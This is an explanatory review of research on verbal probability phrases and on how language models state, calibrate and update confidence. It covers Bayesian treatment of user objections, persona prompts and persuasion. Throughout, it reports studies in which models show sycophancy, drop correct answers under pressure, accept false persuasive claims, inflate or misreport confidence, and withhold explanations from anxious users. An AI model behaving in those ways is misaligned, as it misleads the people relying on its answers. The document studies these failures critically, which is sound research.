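Phrases are also hard to convert back into numbers. *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights* (Weber, 1994) reviews studies in which people took "likely" to mean anything from 0.5 to 0.99, with most readings around 0.8. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, one person may take "likely" to mean at least 50% and another at least 75%. Each person tends to be consistent over time, though some studies contradict this. In health research, *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* found average readings of 10% for "rare" and 84% for "very likely", with wide variation.

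An official glossary solves only part of the problem. *Verbal probabilities* compared people's readings of seven phrases with US intelligence agencies' definitions. The match was almost perfect for "roughly even chance" but poorer for "likely" and "unlikely". People who were better with numbers came somewhat closer to the definitions.

The event being described also affects how people interpret a word like "likely". Weber recounts that people take it to mean a higher probability for rain in London than for rain in Cairo. Their readings behave like a weighted average of the word's usual meaning and how common the event is. *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions* (Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox, 1986) reports tests of students on everyday forecasts and of professional weather forecasters on medical statements. It is sensible to combine a vague word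 with what you know about Cairo, but if the forecaster had already taken the climate into account before choosing "likely", the listener is counting it twice.

Language models add their own distortions. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models rank probability phrases in much the same order as people do but assign higher numbers to them, including the negative ones. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) found that most models' hedges are poorly calibrated unless a prompt or further training improves them. Experimenters' scales can also differ from ordinary usage. Kumaran and colleagues told models that "likely" meant 60–70%, but most people read it as about 80%. A model that used this scale with the public would sound 10 to 20 points surer than it was.

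Numbers are better than words like "likely", but context also affects how people interpret and remember them. Windschitl and Weber, in *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70% — right?* (1999), gave people experts' numerical forecasts and asked how certain the events felt, using scales without numbers. The answers varied with the context. *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* describes an experiment in which people later remembered a higher number for the risk of catching malaria on a trip if the destination was Calcutta than if it was Honolulu. Still, readers can go back and check the number if the writer wrote "70%" rather than "likely".

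### Why "possibly deaf" sounds more probable than "possibly sleepless"

Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, asked people what probability a doctor had in mind when using phrases such as "slight chance" about conditions of varying severity. Most people gave a higher number for stomach trouble than for skin cancer, because stomach trouble is more common. But those who thought they were equally prone to both gave a higher number for cancer. Psychologists call this the *severity effect*.

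Bonnefon and Villejoubert, in *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006), use politeness to explain why people read "possibly" as a higher probability when a condition is more serious. They asked 810 people in France to imagine their doctor saying they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and to imagine the same for deafness. The two conditions are about equally common there, but on average people took "possibly" to mean a probability of 0.59 for insomnia and 0.67 for deafness. The participants then said whether they thought the doctor was unsure or was breaking the news tactfully.

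| | Insomnia | Deafness |
|---|---|---|
| Thought the doctor was being tactful | 17% | 60% |
| Average reading of "possibly" if tactful | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Average reading of "possibly" if unsure | 0.57 | 0.55 |

Within each row, the readings are nearly the same for both conditions, but the share of people who think the doctor is being tactful changes. Raising that share by 43 points, with a gap of about 0.17 between the two interpretations, would increase the average by 0.07, which is most of the effect. The 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure in both cases showed no severity effect (0.57 and 0.56). However, people chose an explanation after giving their numbers, so some may have picked "tactful" to justify a number that was already high.

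Weber instead explains this by the consequences of being wrong. Someone who underestimates their risk of skin cancer may skip check-ups that would have saved their life, which is worse than the few unnecessary appointments that come from overestimating it. So people lean towards the high end of the range a vague word allows. This can explain why people also read probability words as higher when the outcome is especially *good*, which politeness can't explain because good news doesn't call for tact. It also fits *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications*, a study of professional weather forecasters in Southeast Asia. Their likelihood judgments depended on how severe the weather would be, even when they were converting other people's warnings into numbers, and they seemed largely unaware of it.

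But if consequences alone explained this, the 295 people who heard only uncertainty should have leaned towards the high end for deafness too. Politeness therefore seems to better explain how patients hear doctors, and consequences may matter more when people make forecasts themselves.

Speakers sometimes soften bad news. In *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, Sirota and Juanchich (2015) had 132 Americans use one of seven phrases to tell a friend about a 50% risk, either that the friend's second-hand car would break down or that the friend's shares would lose value. In about 42% of cases, speakers said afterwards that they were trying to be tactful or to protect themselves in case they were wrong.

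| Chose a phrase weaker than "evenly probable" | Shares | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers who wanted to inform | 6% | 14% |
| Speakers who wanted to be tactful | 26% | 51% |
| Speakers who were protecting themselves | 47% | 42% |

Even the speakers who only wanted to inform often missed. For the car, 48% of them chose "evenly probable" and 38% chose something stronger.

Softening does no harm if the listener corrects for it by the right amount. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a doctor may say a tumour is "possibly" malignant when she thinks it probably is, and patients often recognise this. Misunderstandings arise when speaker and listener disagree about whether the word is meant to convey probability or tact. If a model writes "you will possibly lose your hearing" and means it literally, many readers will assume it is breaking the news gently. Sirota and Juanchich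 cite evidence that listeners who expect tact also adjust numerical probabilities upwards, so a model giving a number should make clear that it hasn't softened it.

### Should a model round towards caution?

There is a respectable case for exaggerating some risks to vulnerable people. Suppose a child with a stomach ache has a 10% chance of appendicitis. A tired parent might take "10%" to mean "no" and wait until morning. If the model gives the risk as 30%, the parent goes to hospital, and a burst appendix is much worse than a wasted evening. Four of Sirota and Juanchich's speakers gave this kind of reason for exaggerating ("better safe than sorry").

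But the exaggeration misleads a parent who applies her own threshold, say 20%. If she also reads serious risks as higher than the speaker meant, the two errors add up. Other people may also use the number. A nurse who reads the parent's notes and has four children to see will put this child ahead of one with a true 20% risk.

Softening a claim to suit the audience is no safer. *The Perils of Polite Misunderstandings*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports on an article in which Bonnefon and De Neys warn that politeness can be disastrous when the stakes are high.

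The model can protect the child without changing the number by saying, "It's probably not appendicitis, about 1 chance in 10, but go to hospital now, because waiting could be dangerous." If the parent tends to treat 10% as zero, the model can add that in a class of thirty children with the same symptoms, about three would have it. This also fits the message to the listener, but it is meant to help her understand the 10% estimate, whereas rounding up is meant to make her believe a higher one.

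Models seem to adapt in a less helpful way. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a finding by Jackson and colleagues that models are less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario is severe or a user sounds anxious. People who may most need this information therefore get less of it, even though leaving it out may look considerate.

### When the listener is evidence

The listener's identity sometimes affects whether an answer is right. An engineer who asks when the Simplon Tunnel was finished may mean the breakthrough, while a tourist probably means the first trains, and a model's confidence may be higher for one date than for the other.

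Experts may also ask harder questions, since they already know the easy answers. Suppose historians ask 5% of the questions that a model would get right and 10% of those it would get wrong. Learning that the user is a historian then halves the model's odds of being right, from 4:1 to 2:1, and its confidence should drop from 80% to 67%. But this assumes the model has no other information about how hard the question is. Once it has read "When did the Simplon Tunnel open?", it can judge most of the difficulty from the question itself, and learning that the user is a historian should change its confidence little.

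A model can infer users' expertise even when they don't state it. In *Speaking the Right Language* (2025), three of the researchers labelled users in 150 Bing Copilot conversations as beginners, intermediates or experts, and an automatic classifier's labels matched theirs at least 70% of the time.

Experiments that vary only the asker's expertise and record the probability the model states are hard to find. Most experiments instead vary something related, such as the user's tone, the reader's needs or the role the model plays.

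### Praise, insults and a toaster

Zhang and colleagues compared stated confidence with token confidence in 30 open models on eight classification tasks. On two further tasks with free-form answers, they compared stated confidence with how much the meaning varied across five attempts. On individual questions, the correlation between stated and token confidence averaged only 0.135. Models with assistant training were worse calibrated than base models, with an expected calibration error of 0.287 against 0.191. Much of the problem was that stated scores bunched near the top of the scale, which made it hard to tell which answers were less certain.

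To test tone, they ran three of these models, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3.1-8B, on the eight classification tasks with a short remark in front of the prompt. Some remarks were critical (e.g. "Your last answer was full of mistakes"), some were approving (e.g. "You are a genius"), and some were irrelevant (e.g. "Yesterday I talked to my toaster about philosophy").

| Remark | Average stated confidence (0–10) | Correlation with token confidence |
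|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.266 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.146 |
| Approval | 8.81 | 0.130 |
| Irrelevant | 8.65 | 0.178 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a prompt's tone can inflate confidence, but their results suggest that extra text alone may explain much of the increase. Irrelevant remarks raised confidence by 0.23 points. Approval raised it by 0.15 points more than that, and criticism by 0.04 points less. Irrelevant remarks also account for about two-thirds or more of the drop in correlation. The published tests compare each kind of remark only with no remark, so they don't establish that attitude has any effect beyond that of extra text.

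A better comparison would be a dull, sensible sentence of the same length. One of the irrelevant remarks was close to that, but the results are averages over that remark, the one about the toaster, and a sentence about square circles running faster than triangles. The three models also appear to be base versions, so they probably were not reacting to a user's approval as a chatbot might.

The criticism result is still an error, whatever caused it. If a model's last answer really was full of mistakes, it should become less sure of the next one, but these models became slightly surer, by 2 to 4 percentage points. Asking the models to make their stated confidence reflect their token probabilities did not significantly change either measure.

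*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) distinguishes between stated confidence that comes from a model's estimate of its own uncertainty and stated confidence that comes from a habit of style. A stray sentence about a toaster could easily change a habit. Telling the two apart requires comparing stated confidence with accuracy, and the published results for such remarks don't include that comparison.

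### Telling the model who is reading

An informal forum experiment illustrates how a reader's supposed needs can change a model's forecast. Its author asked GPT-4o for the probability that researchers would solve AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, before 2040. The estimate differed little whether the prompt named a researcher or a policy-maker as the audience, but adding an instruction to reassure the reader raised it by nearly 30% in both cases. The author ran each version only eight times, on a single question, so this is weak evidence. Still, a policy-maker who received the higher number would not know that the instruction to reassure had raised it.

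Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, varied what the reader would reward. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model, maths problems with a prompt that praised either caution or confident, concise answers. Each condition had 24 runs. The model hedged in three or four runs under the cautious prompt and in one under the confident prompt, while confident wrong answers rose from four to eight. When set to reason at length, it got 19 problems right under the cautious prompt and 16 under the confident one, so if anything it hedged more when it was more accurate. At the medium reasoning setting, accuracy was the same under both prompts.

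In another pair of prompts, one told the model to show its steps because someone would review its reasoning, and the other asked for only a brief final answer. The model made two confident errors with the first prompt and four with the second. It may have been more careful because it was told to expect a review, or because it wrote out its steps. Ahmed and colleagues also counted hedges rather than asking for a probability, so their results concern how the model expressed itself, not how likely it thought its answers were to be correct.

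### Giving the model a role

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, assigned the role to the model instead of the reader. They told Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o to answer science questions as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. In a separate prompt, they asked the model to estimate how many of ten questions it could answer correctly. All three models gave higher estimates as experts and lower ones as laymen, but their accuracy stayed about the same.

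The role may have changed what the model was estimating, so this may not be the plain error it looks like. A model playing a layman might reasonably estimate how many questions a layman would get right. If so, its mistake was to combine a layman's estimate with its own answers. Either way, the estimate is wrong for a user who wants to know whether those answers are correct.

Llama and Claude also became underconfident when playing people of any race, gender or age group, and more so as women than as men. GPT-4o's confidence hardly varied. (On race the paper is inconsistent, since its introduction and its results disagree about whether an Asian persona raised or lowered confidence.)

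If a role changes a model's accuracy, it should also change the model's confidence. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, tested nine models on 27 tasks and found that expert roles usually helped or made no significant difference. But adding irrelevant details to a role reduced performance by up to almost 30 percentage points. Although such details have no bearing on when a tunnel opened, they can affect how likely the model is to give the right date. If a model's accuracy fell by 30 points, the model would be wrong to keep reporting 80% confidence.

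For factual questions, an expert role may be a reason for slightly less confidence. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) cites work by Hu and colleagues in which expert roles made models worse at recalling knowledge. Expert roles also make answers sound better than they are. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) covered 1,140 questions and 38 expert roles. Automated judges found only small overall differences in quality, although the answers seemed more expert and were harder to read. A reader who takes the professional tone as a sign of accuracy will be too confident even if the model never states its confidence as a number.

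Asking a model to act as a critic can be more useful. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) asked models to estimate the probability that finished programming work was correct. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave it 85%. A reviewer told to look for problems found that the program would still leave out a required field, and gave it 25%. The 60-point drop is legitimate because the new role led the model to a real fault in the code.

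Giving a model the role of critic can also lower all its estimates, whether or not the work is faulty. The study checked for this by comparing the drop on correct work with the drop on faulty work. For one GPT model, the two drops were about the same, and a simple statistical correction of its ordinary scores gave better calibration than the critical role did. Other models lowered their estimates more for faulty work, so the role also improved their discrimination.

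## How far should new evidence, or a user's disagreement, move a model?

Suppose a model is 80% sure that the Simplon Tunnel opened in 1906, and the user pastes in a guidebook page about the opening date. This is the clearest case for a change in confidence, because the page is direct evidence about that fact. Under Bayes' rule, the model should multiply its odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if the answer is right divided by its probability if the answer is wrong.

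Suppose guidebooks confirm 95% of the model's right answers and 5% of its wrong ones, because they sometimes repeat the same mistake. If the page gives 1906, the ratio is 19, so the odds rise from 4:1 to 76:1 and the confidence from 80% to 99%. If the page gives another year, the ratio is 1/19 and the confidence falls to 17%.

The likelihood ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply. If the guidebook gives 1906 and an equally reliable plaque gives 1905, the two ratios cancel and the model's confidence returns to 80%. So a model that has read two conflicting documents should be much less sure than one that has read only the supporting document.

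### An objection is testimony

Often a user just replies, "That's wrong," without citing a source. Such an objection is evidence against the answer only if people are more likely to make it when the answer is wrong than when it is right.

Suppose users object to 70% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. Of 100 answers that deserve 80% confidence, 80 are right and 20 are wrong, so users will object to 16 right answers and 14 wrong ones. When a user objects, the model's confidence should therefore fall from 80% to 16/30, or 53%. Multiplying the original odds of 4 to 1 by 0.2/0.7 gives the same result, odds of about 1.14 to 1.

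| Who is asking | Objects to right answers | Objects to wrong answers | Confidence after an objection | Confidence after no objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary user | 20% | 70% | 53% | 91% |
| A teacher who challenges every other answer | 50% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| A railway historian | 2% | 90% | 8% | 98% |
| Someone who has read only about the 1905 breakthrough | 60% | 30% | 89% | 70% |

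The teacher's challenge should not change the model's confidence. The person in the last row objects more often to right answers than to wrong ones, so their objection should make the model more confident in its answer. If users speak up when they disagree, their silence is mild evidence that the answer is right.

A fall in confidence need not change the answer. At 53%, 1906 is still the model's best guess. The model's odds were 4:1, so on a question with two options it should switch only if the objection is more than four times as likely when its answer is wrong as when it is right. Many experiments count only switches, so they miss smaller changes in confidence, both reasonable and unreasonable.

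### Repeating an objection, or giving a reason

When a user repeats an objection, the model should not treat it as new evidence. Someone who has objected once will probably do so again whether or not they are right, so the likelihood ratio of the second objection is close to 1. If the model counted each of three objections from the ordinary user as new evidence, its confidence would wrongly fall to 53%, then 25%, then 9%. Objections from two people count as two pieces of evidence if they looked up the date separately, but as little more than one if they read the same website.

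*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) describes a test of whether a model is weighing testimony or only reacting to repetition. A wrong answer appears in the prompt one, two, three or six times, either as the same line repeated or as statements by differently named speakers. A model that weighs testimony sensibly should respond more to six speakers than to six copies of one line, while one that reacts only to how often the answer appears should respond about equally to both.

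An objection that comes with a reason is usually stronger evidence than a bare "that's wrong", partly because it is harder to find a reason for a false objection. Suppose users cite a specific source against 30% of the model's wrong answers but only 2% of its right ones. A citation is then 15 times as likely when the answer is wrong, so the model's confidence should fall from 80% to 21%.

The model can also examine the user's reason, which sometimes restores its confidence. If the user says, "It was 1905, because that's when the crews met in the middle," the user has confused the breakthrough with the opening. The objection is then no longer evidence against 1906, and the model should return to about 80%.

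### How well do models update?

Most earlier research checked only whether new information moved a model's probability in the right direction. According to *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), it did not report how far the probability moved.

One way to test whether a model's confidence moves by the right amount is to compare its probabilities with one another. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, gave models unfinished conversations, moral dilemmas and questions about cultural norms. They asked for the probability of an outcome with and without a new fact, and the probability of that fact with and without the outcome. Suppose a model estimates a 60% chance of a business deal, and an 80% chance of a friendly message if there will be a deal and 40% if there won't. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a deal after a friendly message should be 75%. If the model's estimate is 90%, it is 15 points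 too high.

The six models' root-mean-square errors, which give large misses extra weight, ranged from about 20 points for GPT-4o-mini to 45 for Mistral 7B. Averaging five estimates narrowed the range to 24–38 points. These errors show that the probabilities are inconsistent with each other, but not which ones are wrong. A model might update sensibly and still misjudge how often friendly messages precede a deal.

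Another test needs no likelihoods. If a model at 80% expects to be at 85% after more thought, it should already be at 85%. So across many questions, its current credence should not predict which way its credence will move next. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested this by fitting the line

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × current belief,

where β₁, the Martingale score, should be zero. A positive score means that beliefs tend to drift further towards the side they already favour, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.1, a belief at 80% gains 6 points relative to a belief at 20%.

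For models reasoning step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.037 per step on forecasting questions, 0.086 on decisions about whether to accept academic papers, and 0.103 on questions about values. A prompt that encouraged critical thinking hardly helped. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, the score was negative in 12 of 18 cases and never significantly different from zero. In forecasting, scores further from zero were associated with worse Brier scores.

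He and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o, to infer these beliefs from the text. Random errors in its first reading would tend to push the score below zero, so they can't explain the positive results. But GPT-4o could have produced those results by rating longer arguments as more confident. A score of zero doesn't guarantee good updating either, because a model that never changed its beliefs would also score zero. The experiment tested how models respond to their own reasoning, not to outside evidence.

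*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) comes closer to the case of the guidebook and the plaque. The model's confidence fell when a medical case lacked information, but did not respond properly when the evidence in the case conflicted. Its confidence still separated right from wrong answers well, with an AUROC of about 0.87. A model can therefore score well on this measure and still fail to respond properly to conflicting evidence, which is a worry for systems that answer from several retrieved documents. The experiment did not use retrieved documents, so it is only indirect evidence about those systems.

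### Advice of known accuracy

When a source's reliability is stated, we can calculate exactly how far its advice should move a model's confidence. In the Google DeepMind study *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave them advice attributed to a second model, with a stated accuracy from 50% to 100%. The second model did not exist, so the researchers could choose whether the advice agreed with the first answer. They measured confidence from token probabilities, adjusted to match accuracy.

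When there are two options and an adviser disagrees with a model's answer, the model should ideally switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence in its own answer. The main model, Gemma 3 12B, switched far too readily when the prompt hid its first answer.

| Adviser's accuracy | Should switch if confidence is below | Switched at least half the time if confidence was below |
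|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin, so the first row shows the model deferring to noise.

The model's confidence also moved too far. After opposing advice, the average change was 2.58 times the ideal change, compared with 1.10 times after supporting advice. For example, a model that is 80% confident should drop to 63% when it receives opposing advice that is 70% accurate, but a drop 2.58 times as large would take it to 37%. The ratio is unstable when the ideal change is tiny, as it is when an adviser is barely better than chance. But the absolute gap was also large. After opposing advice, the model's confidence was on average 30 points below the ideal.

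Showing the model its first answer had the opposite effect. Even without advice, its confidence in that answer ended up 21 points too high, although it had learned nothing new about the city. When advice opposed the answer, the model switched only 39% of the time, compared with 85% when the answer was hidden. It wasn't just copying the answer it saw, because in an easier task, choosing which of two numbers was even, it changed the answer 74.5% of the time after the researchers replaced its right answer with a wrong one.

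When Gemma could see its earlier answer, as in an ordinary chat, its confidence was 9 points too high after opposing advice. Its bias toward its own answer more than cancelled its overreaction to criticism, so someone who measured only the final confidence would have seen slight stubbornness and missed two large errors. GPT-4o showed both errors too. OpenAI's o1-preview also stuck to answers it could see, but the researchers couldn't check the size of its updates because they had no access to its token probabilities.

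### "Are you sure?"

Real users rarely say how accurate they are. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) challenged four leading models on 200 reasoning and maths questions with either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!" "Are you sure?" should move a model less, because people also ask it when they only want reassurance. Some of the models abandoned right answers when challenged and others kept them, and their accuracy before the challenge did not explain the difference. Saadat and Nemzer also describe the FlipFlop experiment, an earlier test by Laban and colleagues in which such challenges often made models change their answers and lowered their accuracy.

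Lower accuracy after a challenge is bad for users, but it doesn't prove that the model weighed the challenge irrationally. If the experimenters challenge every answer, the challenge carries no information, but the model has no evidence of that. Suppose the model treats the user as the ordinary user from the table above and gives one of two possible answers a probability of 70%. After an objection, that probability should fall to 40%, and the model should switch answers. In the experiment, seven out of ten such switches would replace a right answer with a wrong one. This defence is weaker for maths, where the model can check its own work instead of estimating how reliable the user is.

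A model's judgment can shift even when no one disagrees with it. *From Fact to Judgment* (2025) compared the question "Is this statement correct?" with "Is this speaker correct?", where the speaker had made the same statement in a short dialogue. Models' performance changed by 9.24% on average, with some becoming more inclined to side with the speaker and others more critical.

Longer arguments are more likely to move a model to a wrong answer. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had GPT-4o write persuasive messages for false answers to yes-or-no questions on general knowledge, medical research and hate speech. They sent up to four of these messages to each of six models and measured robustness as the percentage of questions on which the model did not switch from the right answer to the wrong one. Without extra persuasion tactics, GPT-4o-mini scored 84%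 on general knowledge but 43% on medicine, and Llama 3.2-3B averaged 3.5% across the three subjects.

Huang and colleagues expected that asking a model to rate its confidence with each answer would make it more robust to persuasion, as stating an attitude seems to do for people. Instead, robustness fell in 12 of the 18 pairings of model and dataset. For GPT-4o-mini it fell by 18.7 points on average, while Llama 3.2-3B and Mistral 7B mostly became more robust. A request for a rating is not evidence about the answer, so a large effect in either direction is an error. It is also a problem for anyone who measures stated confidence, because asking for the rating can change the model's later beliefs.

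These models are older and mostly small. The measure also counts any switch as a failure, even though some of the messages contained invented statistics that a model without other sources could not easily dismiss. The confidence ratings are more informative. On questions where a model eventually changed its answer, its rating started at about 4.2 out of 5 and fell with each message before the change.

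### Whose answer is it?

Kumaran and colleagues found that models tend to stick with answers they can see, and this tendency also appears in the confidence models state. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models a multiple-choice question and one of its four options, and asked how likely that option was to be right. They varied only whether the option appeared in the model's turn or the user's.

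| How the researchers measured confidence | Average extra confidence when the answer was the model's "own" |
|---|---|
| Probability of the word "true" | 16 points |
| Stated percentage | 18 points |
| Phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 27 points |

The gap in stated percentages ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 for Qwen3 30B.

A model has some reason to trust an answer it has worked out. Here it hadn't worked out anything, because the researchers presented each of the four options in turn as its answer, including the three wrong ones. A user's suggestion is weak evidence, since people guess right more often than chance. So if the model should weigh the two differently at all, it should probably favor the user's suggestion instead.

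Presenting the model's answer as the user's also improved calibration, but these models were so overconfident that almost anything that lowered their confidence scores would have helped. The same framing might make a well-calibrated model underconfident.

### How the user puts it

Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tested which wordings are most persuasive to language models. They worded 3,462 false claims, such as "the capital of France is London", in 19 ways and gave them to open models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. They used only facts that a model had already learned, and counted the model as persuaded if it accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. Averaged over the 16 models in the analysis, some wordings ranked reliably higher or lower than chance.

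| Form | Example | Persuasiveness | Does the difference make sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | "According to the World Factbook…" | high | yes, the source is usually reliable |
| Weak claim | "It might be London" | low | yes, the speaker is unsure |
| Someone else's belief | "My brother believes…" | low | yes, the speaker doesn't vouch for it |
| Supposition | "Suppose London is the capital" | high | yes, but it is no change of belief |
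| Command | "Remember that…" | high | no |
| Emotional appeal | "Just accept the truth that…" | high | no |
| Talking to a child | "Okay sweetie, so…" | high | no |

The last column is an interpretation based on likelihood ratios and isn't part of the study. A model that answers "yes" after "Suppose London is the capital" may be following the user into a hypothetical case. But an order to remember something is at most slightly more common for true claims than for false ones. The models seem to respond to some real signs of reliability and also to irrelevant ones. Du and colleagues recorded only yes-or-no answers, so even the sensible differences may be too large or too small. In the Llama and Gemma families, larger models were less easily persuaded.

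Users can also influence a model by the way they tell a story. In *BayesBench* (2026), models read 100 accounts of personal disputes piece by piece, with the narrator neutral, self-critical or defensive. The facts stayed the same, so the verdict should have too. An outside judge often found that a model's support for the narrator went beyond the evidence so far, at a rate of 72% for defensive narrators, 60% for neutral ones and 56% for self-critical ones. (A friendly or hostile tone that carries no opinion at all should matter even less.)

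### Separating sycophancy from rational updating

*Sycophancy* is a shift towards what the user seems to think or want, beyond what the evidence in the user's words supports. Measuring it requires estimating how strong that evidence is. Atwell and colleagues tried to do this in BASIL by comparing three prompts. The first gives no opinion, the second says that a named third party expects the outcome, and the third says that the user expects it ("I believe…"). They treat the shift from the first prompt to the second as a response to somebody's opinion, and any further shift in the third as sycophancy.

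They report the shifts in log-odds. Assuming natural logarithms, exponentiating each shift gives the factor by which it multiplies the model's odds, and this factor works like a likelihood ratio.

| Model | Third party's opinion | Further factor if the opinion is the user's | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.16 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.38 | 1.08 | 1.49 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.92 | 1.87 | 1.73 |
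| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.96 | 3.20 | 3.19 |

GPT-4o-mini was swayed mostly by someone holding the opinion, whoever it was. The two Llama models largely ignored third parties' opinions and followed the user's, which looks much more like sycophancy. A prompt with only the user's opinion would not have revealed this difference.

But the comparison assumes that the user and the third party are equally reliable. The third party is identified only by a common first name, while the user may have been present at the negotiation. The factor for the ordinary user in the earlier example was 0.7/0.2, or 3.5, which is larger than any factor in the table. If real users were that reliable, none of these models would have moved too far.

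A more serious problem is that BASIL's second measure calculates the ideal probability from the original facts alone and doesn't update it after the user gives an opinion. This gives the opinion a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, although Atwell and colleagues write in their introduction that a rational agent should treat an opinion as evidence. They could fix this by also asking the model how likely the user is to hold this opinion if the outcome will happen, and how likely if it won't.

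One of their main results is that sycophancy increased the error of models that had already moved too far and reduced it for models that hadn't moved far enough. The first half is true by definition, because moving further past the ideal point always increases the error.

Whether a model counts as sycophantic can depend on how reliable we assume the user is. Suppose a model is 80% confident in an answer, and its confidence drops to 60% when a user disagrees.

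| How many times likelier the user is to object when the answer is wrong | Ideal confidence | Verdict on 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | much too deferential |
| 2 | 67% | slightly too deferential |
| 3.5 | 53% | slightly too stubborn |
| 10 | 29% | much too stubborn |

An experiment without a value for the first column can measure how far a model moves but not whether it moves too far. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, acknowledge that this value is usually unknown in conversation. Instead, they examine what a model's deference depends on, using two versions of Claude (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna). Each prompt contained a claim in favour of a wrong answer to a question the model had got right.

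The models followed experts and reference works far more often than they followed the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record, such as a higher percentage of correct answers on earlier questions. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly switched to the source's. Testimony should affect models in these ways. But an unsupported claim influenced them more when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, which is less sensible.

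Shapira and colleagues tested whether models were trying to please the user. They told a model either that the user would see its answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. This makes flattery a less likely explanation, although training that rewarded agreement could have taught models to agree even when the user won't see the answer.

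### The opposite error

A model can avoid sycophancy by ignoring every objection, but this can make its confidence less accurate. In the example of the ordinary user, whose objection should lower the model's confidence from 80% to 53%, staying at 80% would add (0.80 − 0.53)², or about 0.07, to its expected Brier loss. Dropping to 10% would add about 0.19, so ignoring the objection is the smaller error here. But the railway historian's objection should lower the model's confidence to 8%, and staying at 80% in that case would add more than 0.5.

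To test for stubbornness, Shapira and colleagues added questions that the models had got wrong and had the user or a credible source suggest the right answer. These made up half of the questions, so a model that accepted every right suggestion and no wrong ones would have adopted 50% of the suggestions.

| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted a credible source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
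| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 looks much better than Sonnet 5 on a test that measures only sycophancy. But with an adoption rate of 27%, Opus 5 must have rejected at least 46% of the correct suggestions from credible sources. Sonnet 5 must have accepted at least 56% of the user's wrong suggestions. The comparison can't rule out that Opus 5 started out surer of its answers, which would make some of its resistance reasonable.

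Changing the instructions for a single model avoids most of this problem. Prompts that warned models against deferring to the user also made them less willing to follow credible sources, and the two effects had a correlation of 0.87 in the frontier models. In two small open models, Shapira and colleagues set 1,000 of the billions of weights to zero, choosing ones that contributed to sycophantic answers. The models became less sycophantic and kept most of their general abilities, but also accepted fewer correct suggestions from reliable sources. So at least in those two models, deferring to users and learning from evidence depend partly on the same weights.

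When Huang and colleagues instructed GPT-4o-mini to maintain correct answers against persuasive arguments, its robustness rose from 60% to 95%. This is their most encouraging result, but all of the arguments in their test were for false answers, so a model that ignored everything the user said would have scored 100%.

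## How much do models' answers and confidence move when only the wording changes?

Asking "Since which year has the Simplon Tunnel been open?" instead of "When did the Simplon Tunnel open?" gives a model no reason to change its confidence. Researchers have run many tests that change the wording and keep the facts fixed, but in most of them they recorded the model's answer or advice and didn't ask it for a probability.

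As with the experiments on objections, counting only changed answers can hide a large change in confidence. It can also make a tiny change look large, since a drop in confidence from 51% to 49% reverses the answer to a question with two options.

### Rewording the instructions

Xia and colleagues tested ten kinds of confidence score on eleven models and rated each kind from 0 to 1 on three properties.

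- *Robustness*: ask the same question with ten differently worded instructions, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and compare the confidence whenever the answer is the same. A rating of 0.99 means the scores had a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point.
- *Stability*: sample ten answers to one prompt and compare the confidence in those that mean the same thing.
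- *Sensitivity*: compare the confidence in answers that mean different things. The rating is roughly how much further apart these scores are than the scores of equivalent answers.

The table gives the averages over all models on SciQ (science questions) and PopQA (trivia).

| Confidence score | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.99, 0.98 | 1.00, 0.98 | 0.03, 0.07 |
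| Probability of "true" when the model judges its answer | 0.95, 0.93 | 0.97, 0.94 | 0.18, 0.25 |
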